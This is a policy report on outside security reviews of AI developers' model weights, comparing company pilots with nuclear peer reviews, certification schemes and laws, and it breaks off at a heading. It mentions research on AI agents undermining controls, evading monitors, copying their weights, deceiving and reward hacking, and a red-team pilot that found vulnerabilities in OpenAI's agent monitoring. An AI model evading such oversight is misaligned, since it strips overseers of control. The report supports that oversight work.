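Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, gave new powers to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The company must also brief the trust regularly.

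This gives someone other than management a say in whether a review takes place and who carries it out. The trust can refuse a reviewer who seems too close to the company. But it doesn't have to request a review, and the company still proposes the candidates. A review of a report can also stop at checking its evidence and reasoning, without trying to break into a data centre.

Outsiders have since published reviews of parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR lists two. The first, from 20 October, covers the section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and the second, from 5 November, covers the section on automated research and development. Neither is about the theft of weights, but they show that Anthropic will let an evaluator publish its opinion on a named section of a company document. A security firm could do the same for weight security, though it would probably have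 to keep more of its evidence private.

### OpenAI's outside tests up to mid-2026

Outside assessments at OpenAI have mostly been tests of its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about their capabilities and safeguards. This definition doesn't cover reviews of physical security, such as checks on who can enter a server room. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also covers testing of capabilities and safeguards.

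Some of this work touches on conventional security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, from September 2025, describes work with the American and British government institutes for AI testing. The American testers found two vulnerabilities in an OpenAI product. An intruder might use a product flaw as a first step towards the model weights, but a test of the product doesn't check whether the intruder could go on to reach them.

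After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two people from METR and one from another non-profit initially had two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The three reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A security reviewer with a year of access logs could face the same difficulty. An AI agent can search the logs quickly, but someone then has to check what it found and sample what it did not flag.

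### The METR and Redwood pilot

A separate exercise at OpenAI was closer to an ordinary security test. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tried to find weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Each organisation sent one researcher, for a total of about six person-weeks.

The two researchers had access to internal code and documentation and could speak to some of the technical staff. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reports that OpenAI had them escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. A review of weight security would need similar protections for the company's secrets.

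The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the controls on OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI said it had since repaired all those that affected the safeguards in actual use, but METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the repairs.

OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators were not free to disclose what the company redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

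Some secrecy is hard to avoid here, but readers of the summary cannot easily judge how serious the problems were. The summary was also somewhat out of date when it appeared, because the researchers assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

The pilot is somewhat relevant to the protection of weights, since an agent with broad permissions could try to copy them and good monitoring might catch it. But the researchers were examining how agents are supervised, and they didn't assess whether a criminal group, a bribed technician or a foreign intelligence service could take the weights.

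### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same level of access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. If the companies applied these pledges literally, evaluators could see much of what a security reviewer needs, since many employees can read internal documentation and talk freely to the engineers who run the systems.

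Ten days later, OpenAI published the four areas it wants outside safety assessors to work on, along with seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the principles is that the developer should have time to fix findings before the assessors publish them. This works best with a deadline, because otherwise a developer could delay publication by delaying the repair.

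### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives their subject as the alignment of models (whether they behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring systems. The work divides as follows:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about models that undermine the controls on them: whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
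- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests of its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* names deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) as behaviours that these tests ought to capture. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027.
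- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help to correct undesired behaviour. ITPro notes that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns.

None of the four agreements, as the parties describe them, covers the theft of model weights. Apollo's third question comes closest, because a model that tried to copy itself out of the company would presumably count as undermining the company's controls. But Apollo would be studying what the model attempts, not theft by people.

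The terms are still relevant because a security review would need similar ones. OpenAI has drawn up protocols for agreeing on scope, a secure place to work, settling disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the METR and Redwood pilot.

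Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence for it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The same rule would restrict a security review, which also relies on interviews.

#### Do the agreements keep the promise?

Critics think they fall well short of it. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

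The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments and thinks all four organisations are good choices. He agrees, however, that the access is nothing like an employee's. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, their stays are short, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Balesni said that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access, and that none of his colleagues could explain why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

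thezvi reports that OpenAI had dismissed Balesni and two other researchers who read the announcement as a retreat, so they may have grievances of their own. But the main point doesn't depend on their testimony, because the published terms plainly give assessors less than an employee has. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says that access depends on what each evaluation needs. It also connects them with its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. The terms of the next phase should show whether OpenAI still intends to give assessors what Altman promised.

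### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

METR has also run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

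The exercise shows that Google and Meta will share confidential information with an outside evaluator that works with their competitors. It covered the risk that AI agents inside the companies pursue goals their developers don't intend. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round from August to October 2026. As part of its method, METR asks whether a developer's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. Stealing weights would be one such harm, but because the method starts from the agent, it leaves out most of the ways people could steal them.

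Meta has published the weights of some of its models, so a review of weight security would matter only for the models it keeps closed.

Microsoft and xAI did not take part in METR's first round. Either company may have had its weight security reviewed privately, so their absence is weak evidence of how well they protect their weights.

Public rankings don't fill the gap. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall, moved Meta up from sixth to fourth, and moved xAI down from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with outside testers. These grades concern safety in general, so they may not reflect how well a company protects its model weights.

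### Have the leading developers reached about SL3?

Anthropic's ASL-3 and SL3 on RAND's scale are both meant to stop organised criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. But the name ASL-3 doesn't establish that Anthropic is at SL3, or that its closest competitors are probably near it. The table compares Anthropic's description of its measures with the benchmark that RAND published a year earlier.

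| | RAND's SL3 benchmark (2024) | Anthropic's account (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Covered | Only those without access to systems that process the weights |
| Access to the weights | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy; at most 20 people can make one | A second person approves each request; no public figure for how many people can ask |
| Sensitive code | At least two people approve every update | Extra reviews for some changes |
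| Copying and outgoing data | Interfaces that hinder copying | Preliminary limits on outgoing data, with no public figure |
| Outside testing | Review and penetration test by an accredited organisation, required from SL2 | Audits and penetration tests, with no public findings |

The most important difference is that RAND's SL3 covers insiders, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes the employees who can most easily get at the weights. On this point ASL-3 is less demanding than SL3, at least as Anthropic defined it in May 2025. The other differences may reflect what Anthropic chose to publish rather than its practices. For example, fewer than 20 people may well have been able to copy the weights, even though Anthropic didn't say so.

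Anthropic has also had a year and a half since then to strengthen its controls, and had said it would work on its limits on outgoing data and its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Its controls are therefore probably stronger now than its account describes. But its models have become more capable and so more attractive to steal, which may draw better-equipped attackers than those it planned for.

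RAND's newer list of 262 controls would allow a more exact answer, but a developer that started on the day the list came out and kept to RAND's timetable would finish between February and August 2027. Some companies surely had many of the controls already. The total of 262 can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's "more than 100", because one company can count as five controls what another counts as one.

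There is less evidence about the other leading developers. The outside work at OpenAI, Google and Meta dealt with models and agents, so it doesn't allow even the rough comparison in the table. Placing the leading firms as a group at about SL3 on this evidence means relying on one company's description of its own security and assuming that its competitors' security is similar.

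## What have voluntary reviews achieved in other industries?

For years, nuclear operators and ordinary businesses have invited outsiders to check their security. Their experience gives some idea of why organisations agree to a review and what they do with the advice, though few of these schemes publish enough to prove that they improved security. The closest precedent for an AI developer is a service in which foreign experts examine how well a country protects its nuclear material against theft and sabotage.

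### How a nuclear security mission works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has offered the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) since 1995. Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant (2016), in *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews*, trace the service to the many nuclear smuggling cases of the early 1990s, which drew governments' attention to the risk of theft.

A mission takes place only if a government asks for one, and the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) include a model request letter. The agency picks a team leader and experts from other countries, and the host has to approve each of them. A team usually has five to nine experts, according to Nilsson and colleagues. Depending on what the host wants reviewed, the experts may specialise in nuclear law, guards and barriers, transport or computer security.

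The two sides meet three or four months before the visit to agree on the scope, the sites and the people to interview. The team typically spends ten working days in the country, reading laws and procedures, talking to officials and operators, and watching how the protection works at one or more sites. The IAEA thinks the interviews may be the most important part and tells its experts not to turn them into interrogations. The process usually takes nine to twelve months from the formal request to the final report.

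The host can choose from five modules:

- the national system of laws, licensing and coordination between agencies;
- the protection of a nuclear facility;
- the transport of nuclear material;
- the security of other radioactive material, such as the sources that hospitals use;
- information and computer security, both nationally and at individual facilities.

The team compares what it finds with an international treaty on protecting nuclear material, the treaty's 2005 amendment and the IAEA's own guidance. It sorts its conclusions into three kinds. A "recommendation" is an improvement the host should make, and the team must base it on the treaty, a related code of conduct or the agency's highest-level guidance. A "suggestion" is based on more detailed guides or on good practice elsewhere, and the host need only consider it. A "good practice" is an arrangement that goes beyond the host's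 obligations and that other countries might copy.

The host decides how much sensitive information to share. The experts sign a confidentiality undertaking and return or destroy their sensitive notes at the end of the visit. The host can comment on the wording of a draft report. It receives one copy of the final report, and the IAEA keeps another, which it may not pass on without the host's permission.

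All this makes a mission easy for a government to accept, but it limits what the experts can find out. The IAEA states that a mission is neither an inspection nor an audit. It also warns that a team may lack the time or information to judge whether a site's protection is effective, because that judgement can depend on secrets such as how long a barrier delays an intruder and how quickly guards arrive. The team instead examines how the host tests its own protection. The equivalent at an AI company would be to review its penetration testing programme without finding out whether an attacker could get the weights.

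### What became of the advice

The IPPAS mission to Pakistan that ended on 9 October 2026 was the 112th, according to Rediff's *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026). The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) reports that more than 60 countries had hosted at least one by May 2025. The service has lasted, but missions have hardly become more frequent. Nilsson and colleagues counted 74 by October 2016, an average of 3.6 a year, and the 38 since then average 3.8 a year. They wanted about 20 a year, enough for every country with a nuclear programme to host one roughly every five years, but there were far too few qualified experts, and nobody certified those who did serve.

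The public usually learns very little from an IAEA mission. The IAEA announced that Pakistan had a "robust nuclear security regime". Its 2024 announcement on Zimbabwe, reprinted in The Zimbabwean's *IAEA Completes International Physical Protection Advisory Service Mission in Zimbabwe* (2024), said that such a regime "is being established". A practised reader can tell that the second verdict is weaker, but neither announcement gives the number of recommendations or describes any weakness.

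Readers can also take a favourable announcement to mean more than it does. In Pakistan, the IAEA team reviewed the national rules and visited one site, a civilian power reactor that shut down in 2021. The IAEA limited its remark about implementation to "the facility visited". Rediff's headline gave Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which the team hadn't reviewed, a "clean chit" (a clean bill of health). If reviewers visited a single data centre, the press could easily report that the developer's models are safe from theft.

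Some hosts have published much more. Nilsson and colleagues (2016) named the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada as the countries that had released results about their national systems. Canada had ten experts examine all five modules in October 2015, and its regulator published the report the following April with the sensitive parts blacked out. The report made 3 recommendations and 30 suggestions and identified 21 good practices (Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, 2016). Two of the recommendations concerned computer security, and the third concerned a review of the regulator's resources (World Nuclear News, *Canada chooses to share IAEA security report*). The regulator drew up an action plan in response.

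It is harder to establish whether hosts carry out the advice. The IAEA recommends a follow-up mission after three to five years, but only the host can request it. The IAEA reported that by the service's 25th year, 22 of the 96 missions had been follow-ups. Some hosts ask for another full mission instead, and others had received their advice too recently to be due for a follow-up, but many seem never to have had outsiders check the changes they made.

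The follow-up missions that did take place reported progress. World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes review of Hungarian nuclear security* reports "commendable progress" on the recommendations Hungary received in 2013. In Switzerland, a later team found significant progress on the 2018 findings, according to European Nuclear Society's *Successfully Concluded Three IAEA Missions to Europe*. The IAEA also credits the missions with "tangible improvements" worldwide, but it gives no figures. A government that has ignored its recommendations has little reason to invite the experts back, so follow-up missions probably give too favorable a picture.

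The IAEA's reviews of nuclear safety regulators show that reviews can provide better evidence when outsiders return to check progress. World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* reports that by 2024 the UK had dealt with 19 of the 24 recommendations and 10 of the 19 suggestions from a 2019 review. The experts also made six new findings and noted that difficulty recruiting and keeping inspectors had affected some of the regulators. Canada had closed 12 of 20 items from its own 2019 review, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *2024 IRRS follow-up mission report*. These figures don't measure how much safer either country became.

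Security reviewers can't publish everything that safety reviewers do, because details such as the position of guards and cameras need more secrecy than safety regulation does. But a thief would learn little from a statement that a company had fixed 19 of 24 serious findings. An AI developer could publish such a figure without describing the weaknesses, provided the reviewers had confirmed the fixes. METR and Redwood hadn't confirmed OpenAI's fixes when they published the summary of their pilot there.

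### Why nuclear operators review one another

American nuclear operators have reviewed each other's plants since they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's reviews cover safety and reliability rather than theft, but they are instructive because most of the operators reviewed are companies, like frontier AI developers.

INPO visits each plant about every two years with a team that includes staff from other operators. It grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The company's chief executive receives the grade, and chief executives discuss the industry's performance at closed meetings, where a bad grade is embarrassing. INPO can't fine anyone or shut a plant.

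Operators accept this largely because an accident at any one plant would hurt them all. Public fear could lead the government to close or restrict every plant. Under federal law, if the damage exceeds that plant's insurance, every reactor's operator can owe more than $100 million. The industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a weak plant costs its owner more to insure even if it never has an accident.

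American reactors have become much more reliable since then. Around 1980 they produced less than 60 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and since the early 2000s the figure has been about 90 percent. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the federal regulator became stricter over the same years and better-run companies bought many plants, so nobody can say how much.

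The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slowly peer pressure can work. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO then put pressure on the company's board, and senior executives left. The company changed course only after the regulator had used its power to close the plant.

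People who lived near Peach Bottom couldn't read INPO's criticism, because the institute keeps its evaluations confidential. It argues that staff would speak less freely if their words might become public. In 1992 a US federal appeals court let the regulator refuse a public-interest group's request for reports on plant incidents that INPO had supplied voluntarily. INPO's secrecy may well improve the reviews, but outsiders have to trust the industry's account of what the reviews achieve.

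The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended the idea to other countries in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Nearly all commercial nuclear operators belong to it. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, its members agreed to be reviewed at least every four years instead of every six. WANO also keeps its reports confidential, and it has the added difficulty that its members answer to dozens of different regulators.

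AI developers share some of this exposure, since a disastrous theft from one of them could bring stricter rules for all. But they have no common fund that makes each pay for a rival's failure, and a rival's embarrassment can bring them customers. When INPO began, American electricity companies mostly served separate regions and had few secrets to keep from each other. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, but thought it would be harder to apply there because oil companies compete and guard their technology. In this respect AI developers are much more like oil companies than like the electricity companies of 1979.

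### Cyber Essentials and the problem of careful volunteers

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. These are mostly the untargeted attacks that RAND's SL1 is meant to stop. The scheme covers five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, security updates, limits on user access and protection against malware.

An organisation can get the basic Cyber Essentials certificate by answering a questionnaire, which a senior person signs and an outside assessor checks. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the systems, for example by scanning them for known flaws. Both certificates last a year. Certification is generally voluntary, but the government requires it for some contracts. Smaller British organisations that certify all of their operations can get insurance with it.

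A government evaluation of the scheme's impact, published in 2024, relied mainly on what organisations reported about themselves. About four in five certified organisations were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. This shows that customers like the scheme, but it is weaker evidence that the scheme prevents break-ins, because an organisation may not notice a break-in and has some reason to think well of a certificate it has paid for.

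Insurance claims are a better measure because they record losses. The government and its National Cyber Security Centre cite data in which organisations with the controls made 92 percent fewer claims than others. Certification would be very good value for money if it caused all of this difference.

But firms that volunteer may have been safer to begin with. Only about 3 percent of businesses in recent government surveys said they followed the scheme, so those that do are unusual. Suppose, as an invented example, that certification has no effect on claims, and that careful firms make 1 claim a year per 100 firms while careless ones make 10. If all certified firms are careful and 90 percent of uncertified firms are careless, the uncertified group makes 9.1 claims per 100 firms. The certified firms then make 89 percent fewer claims from this difference alone.

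The real scheme probably does help. Prompt security updates close flaws that criminals are known to use, and some firms adopt the controls only because a contract requires them. But the 92 percent figure is usually quoted without adjustment for firms' earlier habits, size or type of insurance, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from certification. Researchers could measure this by changing the system for a random group, as economists did with environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

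There are too few frontier developers to run such an experiment on reviews of weight security. If the companies that invite reviewers suffer fewer thefts than the others, they may have had better security teams from the start. It would be more informative to follow one company over time and record what the reviewers found, what the company fixed as a result, and whether the next review team could still use the same route of attack.

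### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind the agency's safeguards, which are separate from IPPAS. Safeguards inspectors check whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, under agreements that require governments to report what they have. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the agency compares what governments report with what its own inspectors collect and with other sources, such as news and scientific articles. An IPPAS team has much less independent information with which to check its host's account.

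The best argument for the nuclear model is that frontier AI depends on a few large, visible and expensive things. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He thinks international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest developers. Governments could allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, and could tighten the security requirements as models become more capable.

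Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, also thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. Under his proposal, inspectors would visit the largest data centres to check that no chips had gone missing and nobody was smuggling out model weights on a thumb drive. Governments that don't trust each other might trust an agency with expert, international staff.

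Through IPPAS, the nuclear-armed governments of France, the United Kingdom and the United States have let foreign experts review how they protect nuclear material, and China had asked for a review by 2016. If these governments can agree with outsiders on what to show and what to hide, AI companies should be able to do the same.

Sceptics can reply that a nuclear agency works only as well as the agreement behind it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, argues that governments created the IAEA after the destruction of two Japanese cities had made the danger of nuclear weapons plain, whereas experts still dispute when and how advanced AI might threaten international security. He also notes that the IAEA can't punish anyone. It found that Iran had broken its obligations, but the sanctions and the later nuclear deal depended on the major powers. The deal lost much of its force when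 the United States left it in 2018.

Brundage shares some of these doubts. He thinks inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the top hundred, and might not notice if a company switched off an important safeguard. The 2015 deal with Iran was designed to keep the country about a year away from a nuclear bomb, which left time to negotiate. He suggests that an important change in AI might take hours or even seconds, though nobody knows yet whether the most dangerous changes would happen that quickly.

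The argument from concentration is weaker for protecting weights because, although only a few visible companies train frontier models, a thief needs far less hardware to run the finished weights than the developer needed to train them. Belfield says his case would also weaken if algorithms improved greatly or if developers could spread training over many sites. Wasil's point about enforcement matters less for an invited review, since nobody expects the reviewers to impose sanctions. They need only describe the company's weaknesses accurately to the company and, ideally, give outsiders a reason to believe it has fixed them.

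Krawec assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools separately and takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. She rates a public database of information about AI development as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers, which could include announcing outside audits and the results of simulated attacks, is rated medium for feasibility because it depends on their consent. She rates compulsory lists of data centre hardware low because no international body could demand them.

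### What an AI developer could copy from nuclear reviews

Some practices of nuclear reviewers would work almost unchanged at an AI company, but others depend on a government or on equipment that stays the same for years.

| Feature | How it works in the nuclear industry | Would it work for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| The host approves the team | Governments can keep out experts they distrust | Yes, though a company could also keep out its sharpest critics |
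| Graded advice | Each recommendation rests on a treaty, a code or agreed guidance | Yes, if the company and reviewers first choose a standard such as RAND's SL3 controls |
| Notes stay with the host | Experts return or destroy sensitive material | Yes |
| Review by peers | Experts from other countries or plants know the work | Partly, because peers may be commercial rivals |
| A regulator in the background | A national authority can order a site to make repairs | Only where a law or contract supplies something similar |
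| A settled threat | The state defines which attackers sites must withstand | Not yet, because developers choose their own |
| Long intervals between visits | Buildings, fences and reactors change slowly | Only for the parts of a company that also change slowly |
| Counting the material | Missing uranium leaves a gap in the accounts | No, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place |

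The host's legal position may matter most. A country that invites an IPPAS mission often already has a regulator and duties under a treaty. The IAEA leaves the host to decide whether to act on its recommendations, but the host's officials can use them to argue for a bigger budget or a new rule, and can make a power station comply. A developer's security chief, by contrast, may have to ask colleagues for money that they would rather spend on a new model. A Stanley Center report argues that even nuclear security needs both binding rules and voluntary measures such as peer review.

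Reviews of different AI companies are hard to compare because they don't assess security against a common threat. Nuclear sites work to a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers they must be able to stop. AI developers could solve much of this problem without waiting for a government by adopting the same RAND security level and definition of an insider.

The slow pace of reviews is harder to fix. Nilsson and colleagues consider four to six years a suitable cycle for IPPAS, but an AI developer might replace its main model and build several clusters in that time. Even a single mission takes nine to twelve months, so the final report could describe servers that are no longer in use. A company could have outsiders examine its buildings, guards and staff vetting every year or two, and call them back whenever it opens a new cluster or changes who can copy the weights.

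## Which AI developers does a voluntary review reach, and where does law require one?

An AI developer often has no regulator pressing it to act, unlike many of the countries that invite nuclear security reviews, and it decides for itself whether a review is worth the effort. Laws can change that decision, but the closest thing to a legal duty so far is an Illinois act that requires annual audits from 2028 and covers the protection of weights only indirectly.

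### What a developer gains and risks

A developer can have several reasons to invite outsiders:

- Business customers may ask for proof of good security before they buy.
- A government can make a review a condition of a contract, as American agencies do through FedRAMP.
- An insurer may ask for a review, or charge less after a good result.
- Investors may want to know that a competitor can't simply copy what they paid for.
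- A favourable result can help the company's reputation, especially after an incident.
- The reviewers may find a weakness before a thief does.

Most of these reasons are weaker for model weights than for customer data. A company that uses a chatbot wants its own documents kept safe, but if somebody copies the weights, the chatbot still works and much of the harm may fall on strangers. Insurers have hardly any past thefts of weights to base premiums on. Investors do stand to lose, but they can ask for the results in private. Finding weaknesses early is probably the best reason for a review, and it requires no publicity, so a firm could invite reviews for years without the public knowing.

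The reviewers' fee may be the least of a company's concerns about a review. Engineers have to answer questions and fix what the reviewers find, which can delay a release, and the reviewers may leak what they see. A written finding is also evidence of what the company knew. If a thief later copies the weights through a flaw the reviewers reported, the victims' lawyers will want the report, and a court may order the company to hand it over, as one did with Capital One. An executive who worries about this may prefer not to have flaws recorded in writing.

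Mitch and colleagues point out that developers racing each other may see security as a constraint that slows them down, and may invest less in it if they believe their rivals aren't investing. They also cite former employees who described a lax approach to safety and security at leading developers. The case for relying on the market is that developers want to protect their intellectual property, several have published security commitments, and many have the money and expertise to act without government help. Mitch and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the most capable states. A company may well protect itself against criminals and competitors for commercial reasons but see too little profit in stopping a foreign intelligence service.

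### Why silence should give a firm away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, argued that voluntary disclosure can reach nearly every firm. A seller that can prove its quality will do so if that quality is higher than buyers would otherwise assume. Buyers know this, so they take silence as a sign of lower quality.

Suppose three developers score 9, 6 and 3 points for security on a scale that everyone accepts. Each has a review it can publish at no cost, and none can lie about the result.

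1. If nobody publishes, outsiders can't tell the firms apart and credit each with the average, 6.
2. The firm with 9 points publishes, because 9 is better than 6.
3. Outsiders now know that a silent firm has either 6 or 3 points, so they credit silent firms with 4.5.
4. The firm with 6 points publishes, because 6 is better than 4.5.
5. Only one firm is still silent, and everyone can work out that it has 3 points.

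If AI developers were in this position, governments would hardly need to require them to publish reviews, because customers could correctly assume that any developer that hadn't published one was insecure.

### Why the argument stalls

Publishing a security review can help an attacker. Suppose this risk is equivalent to losing 2 points for each firm that publishes. The firm with 9 points still publishes, since it keeps 7. The firm with 6 would keep only 4, which is less than the 4.5 it gets by staying silent, so it doesn't publish, and outsiders also assume the firm with 3 points has 4.5.

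This drawback gives developers a respectable excuse not to publish their results, whether excellent or terrible, so outsiders can't easily tell from a refusal to publish how well a developer did.

Outsiders often don't know whether a review took place either. Suppose there are six firms, two each with security scores of 9, 6 and 3 points, and one of each pair has been reviewed. Publication is free this time. The reviewed firms with 9 and 6 points publish. Four firms stay silent: the three without a review, which have 9, 6 and 3 points, and the reviewed firm with 3. Their average is 5.25, so the firm hiding a bad result looks much better than it is. Hiding a bad result is easiest where reviews are rare. If only one firm in ten has been reviewed, the average of the silent firms rises to about 5.9, almost the industry average of 6.

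Developers could remove much of this cover without publishing any weakness by announcing who reviewed them, when, and against which standard. Outsiders would then know which firms were withholding a result. They would still need a common scale, because developers now choose their own targets, and they would have to care enough about stolen weights to act on what they learned.

### RAND's comparison of four approaches

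If market pressure is too weak, other institutions can add to it. Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in American schemes that make organisations follow security standards. They say they studied seven schemes but list eight, which cover nuclear reactors, chemical plants, the electricity grid, classified contracts, defence contracts, cloud services, health records and payment cards. Between January and March 2025, they held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

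They concluded that a working scheme needs four elements:

- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it;
- security requirements that tell companies what to protect and how well;
- a way to verify compliance, such as audits, inspections or mandatory reports;
- consequences for failure, such as fines or the loss of a contract.

Where one of these was weak, the schemes achieved less compliance and left more gaps. An invited review provides some verification and can use requirements from RAND or NIST, but failing it has no consequences unless a customer, an insurer or the developer's own board imposes them.

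Mitch and colleagues then rated four possible approaches for AI developers. They rated how well each approach *limits* the burden on industry, so the table reverses that rating to show the burden itself.

| Approach | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates duties for high-risk developers; a new institute in the Commerce Department inspects them and can suspend their operations | High | High | Heavy |
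| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to federal agencies pass an assessment by a third party | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium writes the controls, arranges audits and lists certified firms in a public register | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Firms choose their own practices; agencies offer intelligence, simulated attacks and staff vetting | Low | Low | Light |

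Invited reviews belong in the last row, although they could become part of an industry certificate. The two middle approaches have the same weakness as invited reviews, because a developer can stay out. Mitch and colleagues expect that such schemes would have to keep their requirements modest to attract members. They see one advantage in industry certification, which is that companies that helped write the rules may follow them more willingly, and the rules may fit the systems better.

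Mitch and colleagues give reasons for each rating, but the ratings are judgements, because nobody has run the four approaches side by side and counted thefts. They caution that the older schemes arose under particular political conditions, so some features may reflect compromises rather than good design. The high rating for government standards also assumes a capable regulator. According to the study's findings, an institute without enough expert staff could do worse than the table suggests.

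The order of the ratings is still plausible, because a scheme normally covers more firms if they cannot leave it. People who accept that order can disagree about what to do. Mitch and colleagues think strict government rules may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophes, while someone who expects smaller harms may prefer an industry scheme. Strict rules could also keep small companies out of the market, or slow American firms while foreign competitors carry on.

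### Where law changes the choice

None of the instruments in the table makes a developer let outsiders try to steal its weights. They differ in how close they come.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Is weight security covered? | Who picks the reviewer? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Yes, with outside reviews under certain conditions | The developer | A summary, where necessary |
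| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes, but only as the developer's own framework describes it | The developer, within rules on conflicts of interest | A summary and a redacted audit report |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Yes, as a subject of the developer's framework | Nobody, as no audit is required | The framework and reports on new models |
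| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers take part voluntarily | No review of developers' own security | Agencies assess the models themselves | No publication required; the tests are classified |

#### The EU Code of Practice

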